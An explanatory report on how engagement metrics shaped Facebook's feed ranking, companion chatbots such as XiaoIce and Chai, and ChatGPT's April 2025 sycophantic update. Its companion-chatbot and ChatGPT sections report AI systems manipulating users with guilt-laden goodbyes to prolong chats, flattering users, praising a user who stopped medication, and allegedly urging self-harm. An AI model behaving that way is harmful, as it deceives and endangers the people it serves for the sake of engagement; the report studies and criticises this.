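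BuzzFeed had a commercial interest, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own analysis supported BuzzFeed's position. A November 2018 memo found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. Its author warned that some publishers would choose profit over their audience's well-being.

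Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and politicians may have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their negative campaigns. Still, the adaptation they describe fits Goodhart's law, since angry comments earned points and the formula had no term for whether an exchange was friendly.

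Facebook's staff did try to add such distinctions. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022), a collection of Haugen's documents, includes a plan to stop counting bullying, excessive comments and engagement bait toward MSI. Mosseri had told the public at the launch that engagement bait was not a meaningful interaction.

Two Facebook employees responded to the reports without disputing the weights. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed and that a ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that this was why Facebook had a team to track down the problems.

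### From friends to entertainment

In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta the following year. The case depended largely on what the company's products were. The FTC alleged that the company had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It described this as a market of apps for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta's main rival was Snapchat.

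Meta replied that such a market no longer existed, and that it competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time and attention. This description helped Meta's legal defense, because adding those two companies to the market took Meta's share below the level of a monopoly.

In 2018, Mosseri said that Facebook was built to bring people closer together. In April 2025, Zuckerberg testified that the services had moved from friends and family toward "more of a broad discovery-entertainment space", as Michigan Public's *Meta and the FTC face off in court over monopoly claims* (2025) reports. Bloomberg Tax's *Zuckerberg Revisits Instagram Buy in FTC Meta Monopoly Case* quotes him as saying that connecting with friends "remains one of our priorities". But he also said that most of the experience was about exploring interests and entertainment, and The Indiana Lawyer quotes him calling this "the trend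 the whole history of the company".

Meta won *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the company held no monopoly in the relevant market. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, especially Reels, which are algorithmically selected short clips from strangers.

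These figures come from Meta's internal records of January 2025. They are better evidence of what the apps had become than Zuckerberg's testimony, but they do not show who wanted the change. The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts. Boasberg concluded that people were posting less in public and sending more private messages, so the feeds had fewer friends' posts to show. He also noted that users' friend lists had gone stale. A Facebook employee had suggested in 2018 that ranking was partly responsible for the stale lists. Because the feed hid dull posts, adding a friend had no downside, and friending came to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday".

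Boasberg also relied on experiments. When Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others, time spent hardly changed in either group. Instagram users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than users without it. He took this as evidence of what people really want, although they say in surveys that they want more posts from friends. That conclusion depends on accepting time spent as the measure of what people want. Zuckerberg had argued in 2018 that people could spend less time on Facebook and get more out of it, and an experiment that records only time spent can't test that claim.

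The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026. It argues, among other things, that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly on the date the FTC sued, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*. The appeal was still pending in late August, when the Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting Meta, described in its *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026).

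### What the feeds optimize in 2026

Meta now publishes "system cards", short descriptions of how its ranking works, and updated the two for Facebook's feed in June 2026. One of them, *Facebook Feed AI system*, covers posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows. A small model narrows these to about 500, and larger models then predict, among other things, whether the user will scroll past a post and how strongly they want to interact with the person who wrote it.

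A separate system handles posts from strangers. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists its predictions of how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it privately on another platform or take a screenshot. Meta still predicts separately whether someone will reply to an invitation. Neither card lists a prediction for commenting, which earned the most points in 2018, but both lists are partial, and the first system uses past comments to help estimate interest in a friend.

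The feeds clearly optimize a mixture of predicted actions, including viewing time, but the cards don't give the weight of each action. Those weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the 2018 calculation with current numbers. The cards also leave out the surveys that Meta, in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), said it used alongside predictions of behavior.

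Meta chooses to report mostly views and time spent. In *2026* (2026), a company post from January, Meta credits ranking improvements with a 7% rise in views of feed and video posts on Facebook, and other optimizations with a 20% rise in time spent on Threads, its text-based app. According to Business Today (2026), executives told investors in July that people were spending over 10% more time on Instagram than a year earlier, and attributed the increase to new AI recommendations.

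Meta still uses its old description in places. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) says that "by far, the most common experience" in the American feed is to see link-free posts from friends or groups. In the report's table for April to June, friends account for 20.2% of views and groups for 14.6%. Recommended posts from strangers account for 36.6%, more than friends and groups combined.

### The phrase and the metric

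Engagement on Facebook fell during 2017. The News Feed team adopted "meaningful interactions" as its goal in November and settled the formula's weights in December, so nobody coined the phrase in January to justify a finished formula. But according to the documents, the change was meant to reverse the decline in comments and other engagement and to encourage people to post more.

The weights fit that purpose better than they fit the phrase "meaningful social interactions". In the surveys, people said that who interacted with them mattered more than how, but the formula gave more weight to the kind of interaction, which could change its value thirtyfold, than to the tie between the people, which could change it by little more than threefold. If the multiplier for strangers had been below about 0.23, the family photo would have scored higher than the argument. Many people also placed little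 value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words of text scored as much as a substantial comment.

The phrase "meaningful social interactions" probably had some effect. If Facebook had wanted only comments, it would have had little reason to give less weight to those from strangers, or to survey people about which feedback they found meaningful. Short-term advertising revenue also doesn't explain why Facebook would turn away from video that people were watching more and more.

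Later decisions suggest that Facebook cared more about the MSI metric than about the quality of the interactions it counted. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed a wider rollback of the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on political and health posts had reduced the spread of false content. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

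By then, the ranking team had lost some of its enthusiasm for MSI. In early 2019 it concluded that optimizing for the metric was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to Facebook, and that ranking public content was a better strategy. That team, at least, had treated conversation between friends as a way to get people to visit more often.

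## Companion chatbots: when a longer conversation counts as success

Facebook's formula rewarded conversations between people. Companion chatbot companies offer conversation with the software itself, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Someone who asks an assistant to book a ticket would rather finish in two messages, but companion customers come for the conversation, so these companies can plausibly treat a long one as a success.

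### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) calls it "an AI companion with an emotional connection", meant to satisfy people's need for communication, affection and social belonging. Its designers gave it the persona of a sympathetic 18-year-old girl with a sense of humor. By July 2018 Microsoft counted 660 million active users in five countries.

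Developers usually judge a task assistant by how often it completes the task. For social chatbots, Zhou and colleagues propose conversation-turns per session (CPS):

CPS = total conversation turns ÷ number of sessions

If three sessions last 4, 10 and 55 turns, the CPS is 23. XiaoIce's reported average from 2016 to 2018 was also 23, up from 5 at launch and 19 in 2015. Digital assistants scored between 1 and 3. Conversations between people scored 9 in the team's own user study, and the paper calls XiaoIce's score "substantially better". But people end chats with friends for many reasons, so the lower score doesn't mean they enjoyed those chats less.

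The team knew that a chatbot could inflate its CPS by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?", which may prolong a session but won't make users want another one. The team therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and tracked the number of active users. It even added skills that shorten sessions, such as weather reports and control of household devices, because it expected a useful companion to earn more trust in the long run.

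The XiaoIce paper describes a system that learns to maximize expected CPS (conversation-turns per session), but the team built it from many separate models and hand-written rules, which they did not train jointly on that reward. They used CPS mainly to decide what to release. For example, one module detects signs of boredom, such as "OK" or "go on", and suggests a new topic. In a month-long A/B test, it raised the CPS of ordinary chat by 0.5. The team also released a module that tracks users' emotions. It had no significant effect on CPS, but the number of active XiaoIce users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

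The training labels also favored longer conversations. Raters gave a candidate reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would probably keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic and likely to drive it forward. In one example, a user has a stomach ache. "Have you been drinking hot water?" gets a 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" gets a 2. The second reply is better for CPS, though the first may be more useful to someone in pain.

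XiaoIce's longest text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier paper about the chatbot, presents such sessions as proof of its value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues worried that users might become addicted or isolate themselves. They describe a 30-minute session limit to protect users' health, so the team was limiting conversation length while also using it to judge new features.

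The metric fits the description of XiaoIce as a companion, but both appear in a paper written four years after the launch, so the paper doesn't show which came first. Long conversations also had commercial uses. The Japanese version sent people grocery coupons when it detected a need during a chat, and these led to more purchases than coupons sent through the usual channels.

### Chai trains on whether users reply

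Chai Research, a chatbot company, made conversation length a training target. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe the chatbots on its app as "designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional characters". They treat all of these as entertainment and say that the critical thing to optimize is how engaging and entertaining the chatbots are. If the company had taken "mentor" or "friend" more literally, it might have asked whether users acted on the advice or felt better afterwards.

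The researchers began with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then had to find out which of its replies people found engaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took labels from what users did next. The simplest label records whether the conversation continued:

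label = 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise.

Another label is 0 if the user presses a button to get a different reply, and 1 if not. The researchers also tried labels based on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

The researchers trained a small reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a 1. Each time a user writes, the chatbot generates four candidate replies, and the app shows the one the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, changes what users read without changing the chatbot's parameters. Choosing among sixteen candidates made conversations 13.6% longer than choosing among four. The researchers kept to four because more candidates cost more and take longer to generate, and even a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

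The researchers ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without a reward model, comparing the average number of messages users sent per session. These tests usually took twelve hours. Conversation length was a quick proxy for retention, which the paper calls the overall metric that companies often aim to optimize. Measuring retention took thirty days and required groups of at least 10,000 new users.

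One thirty-day experiment compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. The model that predicted requests for a different reply hardly lengthened conversations, yet its effect on retention was twice as large. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the two ranges don't overlap. Conversation length was therefore an unreliable guide even for a company that cared only about bringing users back.

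Chai's normal procedure could have missed this. The researchers generally ran a retention test only if a reward model had beaten the previous best on conversation length, and a model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would have had little chance of qualifying. They judged the models trained on star ratings by conversation length alone, which rose by at most 9.8%. Readers of the paper therefore can't tell whether those models made users happier or more likely to return.

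The paper's abstract gives a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%", but the largest gain in the results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. The text also has placeholders where some numbers should be. The 30% gain in retention matches the results, but it is a relative figure. If 10 of every 100 users had stayed without the reward model, 13 would have stayed with it.

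These experiments show what Chai was doing in 2023, with a chatbot that is tiny by 2026 standards, but not what the company rewards now.

### When users say goodbye

A label based on whether the user keeps talking counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it is a kind "good night". When a user writes that it is time for bed, the reward model learns to score "Sleep well" low, because it usually ends the conversation, and "Before you go, can I tell you something?" high, because it often gets an answer. Meta's chatbot, which was rewarded for heart reactions, had the opposite problem and said goodbye too often.

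De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two people checked the chatbot's reply to each goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint of something the user would miss, or a description of the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

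| App | How it described itself | Revenue | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | "Free, Private, and Unrestricted AI character chats" | Ads and paid extras | 59% |
| Talkie | "Create Your AI-Powered Universe with Talkie" | Ads and paid extras | 57% |
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | Paid extras | 31% |
| Character.AI | "Millions of user-created Characters and voices" | Paid extras | 26.5% |
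| Chai | "Social AI platform" | Ads and paid extras | 13.5% |
| Flourish | "24/7 Wellness Buddy" | No ads or paid extras | 0% |

The average for the five commercial apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a mental health app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this, and they take it as a sign that an app's purpose affects its behavior. They may well be right, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in its description, legal form and revenue.

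Among the other five, neither the description nor the revenue model predicts the result very well. Replika, which claimed to care, had more than twice Chai's rate. Of the three apps with advertising, one had the highest rate of the five and another had the lowest. Chai's low rate is especially surprising because it is the only company of these known to have trained a reward model on whether users keep talking. Perhaps it had changed its methods by 2025, or perhaps few goodbyes appeared in the training data. De Freitas and colleagues could see only the replies, and they leave open whether the manipulation came from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. On apps where users create the characters, some of it may also come from how users wrote them.

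The researchers next tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after the neutral farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

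Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. Three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and some were being polite. In a second experiment, people who received the "one more thing" message reported enjoying the chat no more than people who received a neutral farewell. A company that counted messages would have recorded their extra replies as a success.

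Measuring thirty-day retention might catch some of these tactics but could well miss the one that delayed people most. Another 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral farewell scored 46 and the needy "I exist solely for you" message scored 70. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people in the chat most effectively, scored 43, not statistically different from the neutral farewell. These people were imagining an app, so their answers are weaker evidence than real cancellations.

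### Loneliness and dependence

The makers of companion chatbots have a reasonable case for counting messages. Nobody has to talk to XiaoIce, and a person who wants company and gets an hour of it has received what the product promised. Irvine and colleagues call one alternative, human ratings, subjective, expensive and hard to scale. On Chai's app, 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which leaves little room to tell a good reply from an excellent one.

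There is also evidence that the conversations help. According to a review of research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), experiments have found that talking to a companion temporarily relieves loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. Talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges that an always-available companion may provide crucial support to people with depression or anxiety.

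In another experiment that the review describes, people who texted daily with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely than those who texted with a chatbot. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These results support offering people some conversation, but not making it as long as possible. In an earlier week-long study of loneliness by De Freitas and others, participants talked to a companion for a fixed 15 minutes a day, so the study can't show whether an hour would have helped more or done harm.

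*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes findings that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for people who already lack support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. People who are already unhappy may also turn to chatbots more, so this link doesn't establish how much of the harm the chatbots cause.

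Users' accounts give a sense of what dependence is like. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Others had grown used to a companion's affection and were hurt when its behavior changed. Users similarly described feelings close to grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. Someone in this position may send as many messages as someone who is having a good time, so a message count can't be used to tell them apart.

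### Character.AI and Replika

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, are partly about how the company described its product. In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its platform as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. Some of the characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A long session is a fairly natural sign of success for entertainment, but when the character is posing as a therapist, it could equally mean that the user is getting worse.

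Kentucky sued Character.AI in January. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The same month, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, settled a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III. In October, Kentucky filed an unredacted complaint alleging that chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026). A Chinese summary, IT之家's *聊天机器人怂恿用户自残、挨饿，Character.AI遭肯塔基州指控“产品存在缺陷”* (2026), also reports the allegation that the company put engagement ahead of children's welfare.

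If true, that would be serious evidence about the company's priorities, but it wouldn't identify a training objective. To establish that Character.AI trained its models to prolong conversations, Kentucky would need evidence like Chai's paper, such as a label, a reward or a launch test. The same kind of evidence would be needed for Replika. Zhou and colleagues note that an early, open-source version of Replika chose among retrieved and generated replies much as XiaoIce did. That explains how Replika produced its replies, but not which ones its developers counted as successes.

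Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, but the states object that these limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They also want the court to protect users' private conversations in any sale. These conversations are sensitive, and Chai made its labels from the same kind of record, so a buyer could use them to work out which replies kept people talking.

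## ChatGPT: an assistant selected by user approval and daily return

OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an assistant that helps people get a job done, whereas companion apps sell conversation. At first the company had little interest in counting how often people used ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization and released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a hastily built demonstration. Its staff were used to judging demonstrations by whether they impressed people.

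Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop moneymaking products. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. He recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used the chatbot. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

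Turley was recalling events from more than two years earlier, but he had no obvious reason to invent opposition to his own team's metrics. The reporters also interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

### Three ways to score an assistant

An assistant is usually judged by whether it completes its tasks, but OpenAI often can't observe whether ChatGPT has done so. If ChatGPT explains how to unblock a sink, only the user sees whether the water drains. The company can much more easily record whether the user liked the answer and came back.

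User approval and daily return are reasonable proxies for helpfulness. People often like good answers, and they tend to return to tools that work, which is why Kohavi and Longbotham recommend sessions per user for search engines. But someone who asks for an opinion on a weak business plan may dislike a candid answer that saves them from a bad loan. A flattering answer could earn a thumbs-up and bring them back the next day to plan the launch. Similarly, a user who has fixed their sink has less reason to return than one whose first repair failed.

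*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tests how far approval and accuracy diverge by comparing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were instructed to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strong flatterer 8.7%.

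The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 used a version to get feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality.

A company that chose by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version, while the quality of the emails would not have given it a clear winner. But accuracy was measured on a separate benchmark, so participants may never have seen the objective version get something right that the others got wrong.

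### Training on head-to-head choices

OpenAI was training ChatGPT on user approval before April 2025. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reports that the model did well with users largely because of data from head-to-head comparisons. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

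One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the method trains a language model to copy users' preferences, after which engineers can "max out the score". OpenAI hasn't published its formula. The standard way to learn from such choices is to give each answer a score r and assume that

probability that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match users' choices. If A scores one point more than B, users should prefer A about 73% of the time. The scores can then serve as a reward signal. They reflect which answer people chose but not why, so a useful correction and a pleasant compliment can receive the same score.

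Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. OpenAI ran similar comparisons of its own to calculate a "win rate". The model had learned from people's choices between two answers, so doing well in more comparisons of this kind is weak evidence that it had become a better assistant.

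The number of daily users is a more independent measure, and it rose by what one person called "a 'wow' bump". GPT-4o could also handle images and audio, so the training data may not explain the whole increase. Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using those signals in later updates because the model was popular.

### The April 2025 update

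For the update planned for April, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, trained in slightly different ways. They wanted improvements in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. A version called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

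HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, describes a vaguer warning. It reports that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. In both accounts, managers weighed good test results against the testers' impressions and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

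OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more alarming exchange, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user on speaking "your truth".

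By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Problems in the April training therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy.

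### What trained HH and what selected it

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

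A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. As an invented example, suppose that

reward = p + w × t,

where p is the primary score, t is the chance of a thumbs-up and w is the weight on thumbs. A candid reply to the weak business plan has a p of 0.8 and a t of 0.5. A flattering reply has a p of 0.6 and a t of 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.90 to 0.78. With w at 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The order changes at 0.5, though both primary scores stay the same. OpenAI has not disclosed the weights it used.

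OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of training in that account, but presented the thumbs signal as an addition in the later post. Perhaps it had previously used the same data in another way.

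OpenAI used daily return, along with user preference, to choose among finished models. None of these accounts says that the company trained HH to bring people back.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it used some of the same information as the training. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model rewarded for earning thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them. Meta's researchers, who rewarded their chatbot for heart reactions, measured helpfulness separately and saw it fall.

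OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. But OpenAI had no launch test for it, so it could apply the rule at launch only by relying on its testers' impressions. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and later said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

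Outsiders can check little of this. Researchers at Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. They also asked what score a model had to reach before release.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out that August, and the company called it "less effusively agreeable". User approval still helped train the router, the part of the system that decides which model answers a request. According to OpenAI's announcement, the router learns continuously from users' preferences and from when they switch models. It also learns from measured correctness, which flattery can't improve.

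Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. These results concern users in distress, so they don't measure how often the model flatters other users.

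Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told him to take "such strong bonds with 4o as a measure of success". By that standard, an assistant would be judged much like a companion. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still used it every day.

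### Less time, more daily users

In August 2025, three days before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". But it also watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly because, it said, returning showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

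The statement justified a metric OpenAI was already using, since daily return had helped it select HH in April. It also gave a commercial reason to care about return, because people who find ChatGPT helpful may "subscribe for the long haul". OpenAI didn't explain how it measures whether people have done what they came for.

OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives a reason to doubt that frequent use always reflects usefulness. Beginning in the fall of 2024, the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. As with companion apps, unhappiness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse, but either way, frequent use was a poor indicator of well-being.

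In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by year's end.

The goal is compatible with the August statement, because people can visit daily without staying long. It was a target for staff, and the reporting doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on it directly. But it gave employees a number and a deadline for daily use, and OpenAI has published no equivalent target for completed tasks.

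The competition soon also affected training plans. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that on December 1, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT quickly and delayed work on AI agents and advertising. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals" and gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. Schechner and colleagues understood this as a call to rely more on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

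OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It has since published two measures of how people's use grows after they sign up, in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). "Depth" is the number of messages a person sends per day, which rose 50% after six months. "Breadth" is the number of kinds of task a person has tried, which doubled. Breadth fits the description of an assistant better, because people can send more messages simply because they need more attempts at the same problem. OpenAI presents both as evidence of adoption, and hasn't said whether it uses either to approve new models.

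### Personal advice and the falling share of work

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that it had learned how much people relied on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company said it had seen less of this use even a year earlier, and that it "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

Some employees had seen the risk much sooner. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, she worried about vulnerable people trusting a model nobody had trained to provide therapy.

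OpenAI's usage data shows that ChatGPT has become less of an office tool. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, compares July 2024 with September 2026:

| Share of consumer requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |

"Practical guidance" has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, the month before the HH update. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests by September 2026, while coding help had fallen to 4.6%.

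The figures come from a language model that sorts a million messages a month from adult users. Because they are shares, the number of work requests could have risen even as the percentage fell. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that the sample excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, and so probably underrepresents business and technical use. Some of the decline may reflect people doing their work in those products instead. Practical guidance is also a much broader category than deeply personal advice.

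Even so, the shift toward advice makes success harder to measure. A developer can run code to see whether it works, but advice about a quarrel or a career may take months to prove right or wrong, if it ever does. A user can give a thumbs-up immediately. As more users ask for advice, a company has more reason to rely on approval, and approval becomes easier to win by agreeing with the user.

### Sycophancy in 2026

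Current models still favor the user's side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) mainly measured whether a chatbot offered more arguments for the choice a person was leaning toward than against it. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. They found no significant trend toward more or less sycophancy since 2024.

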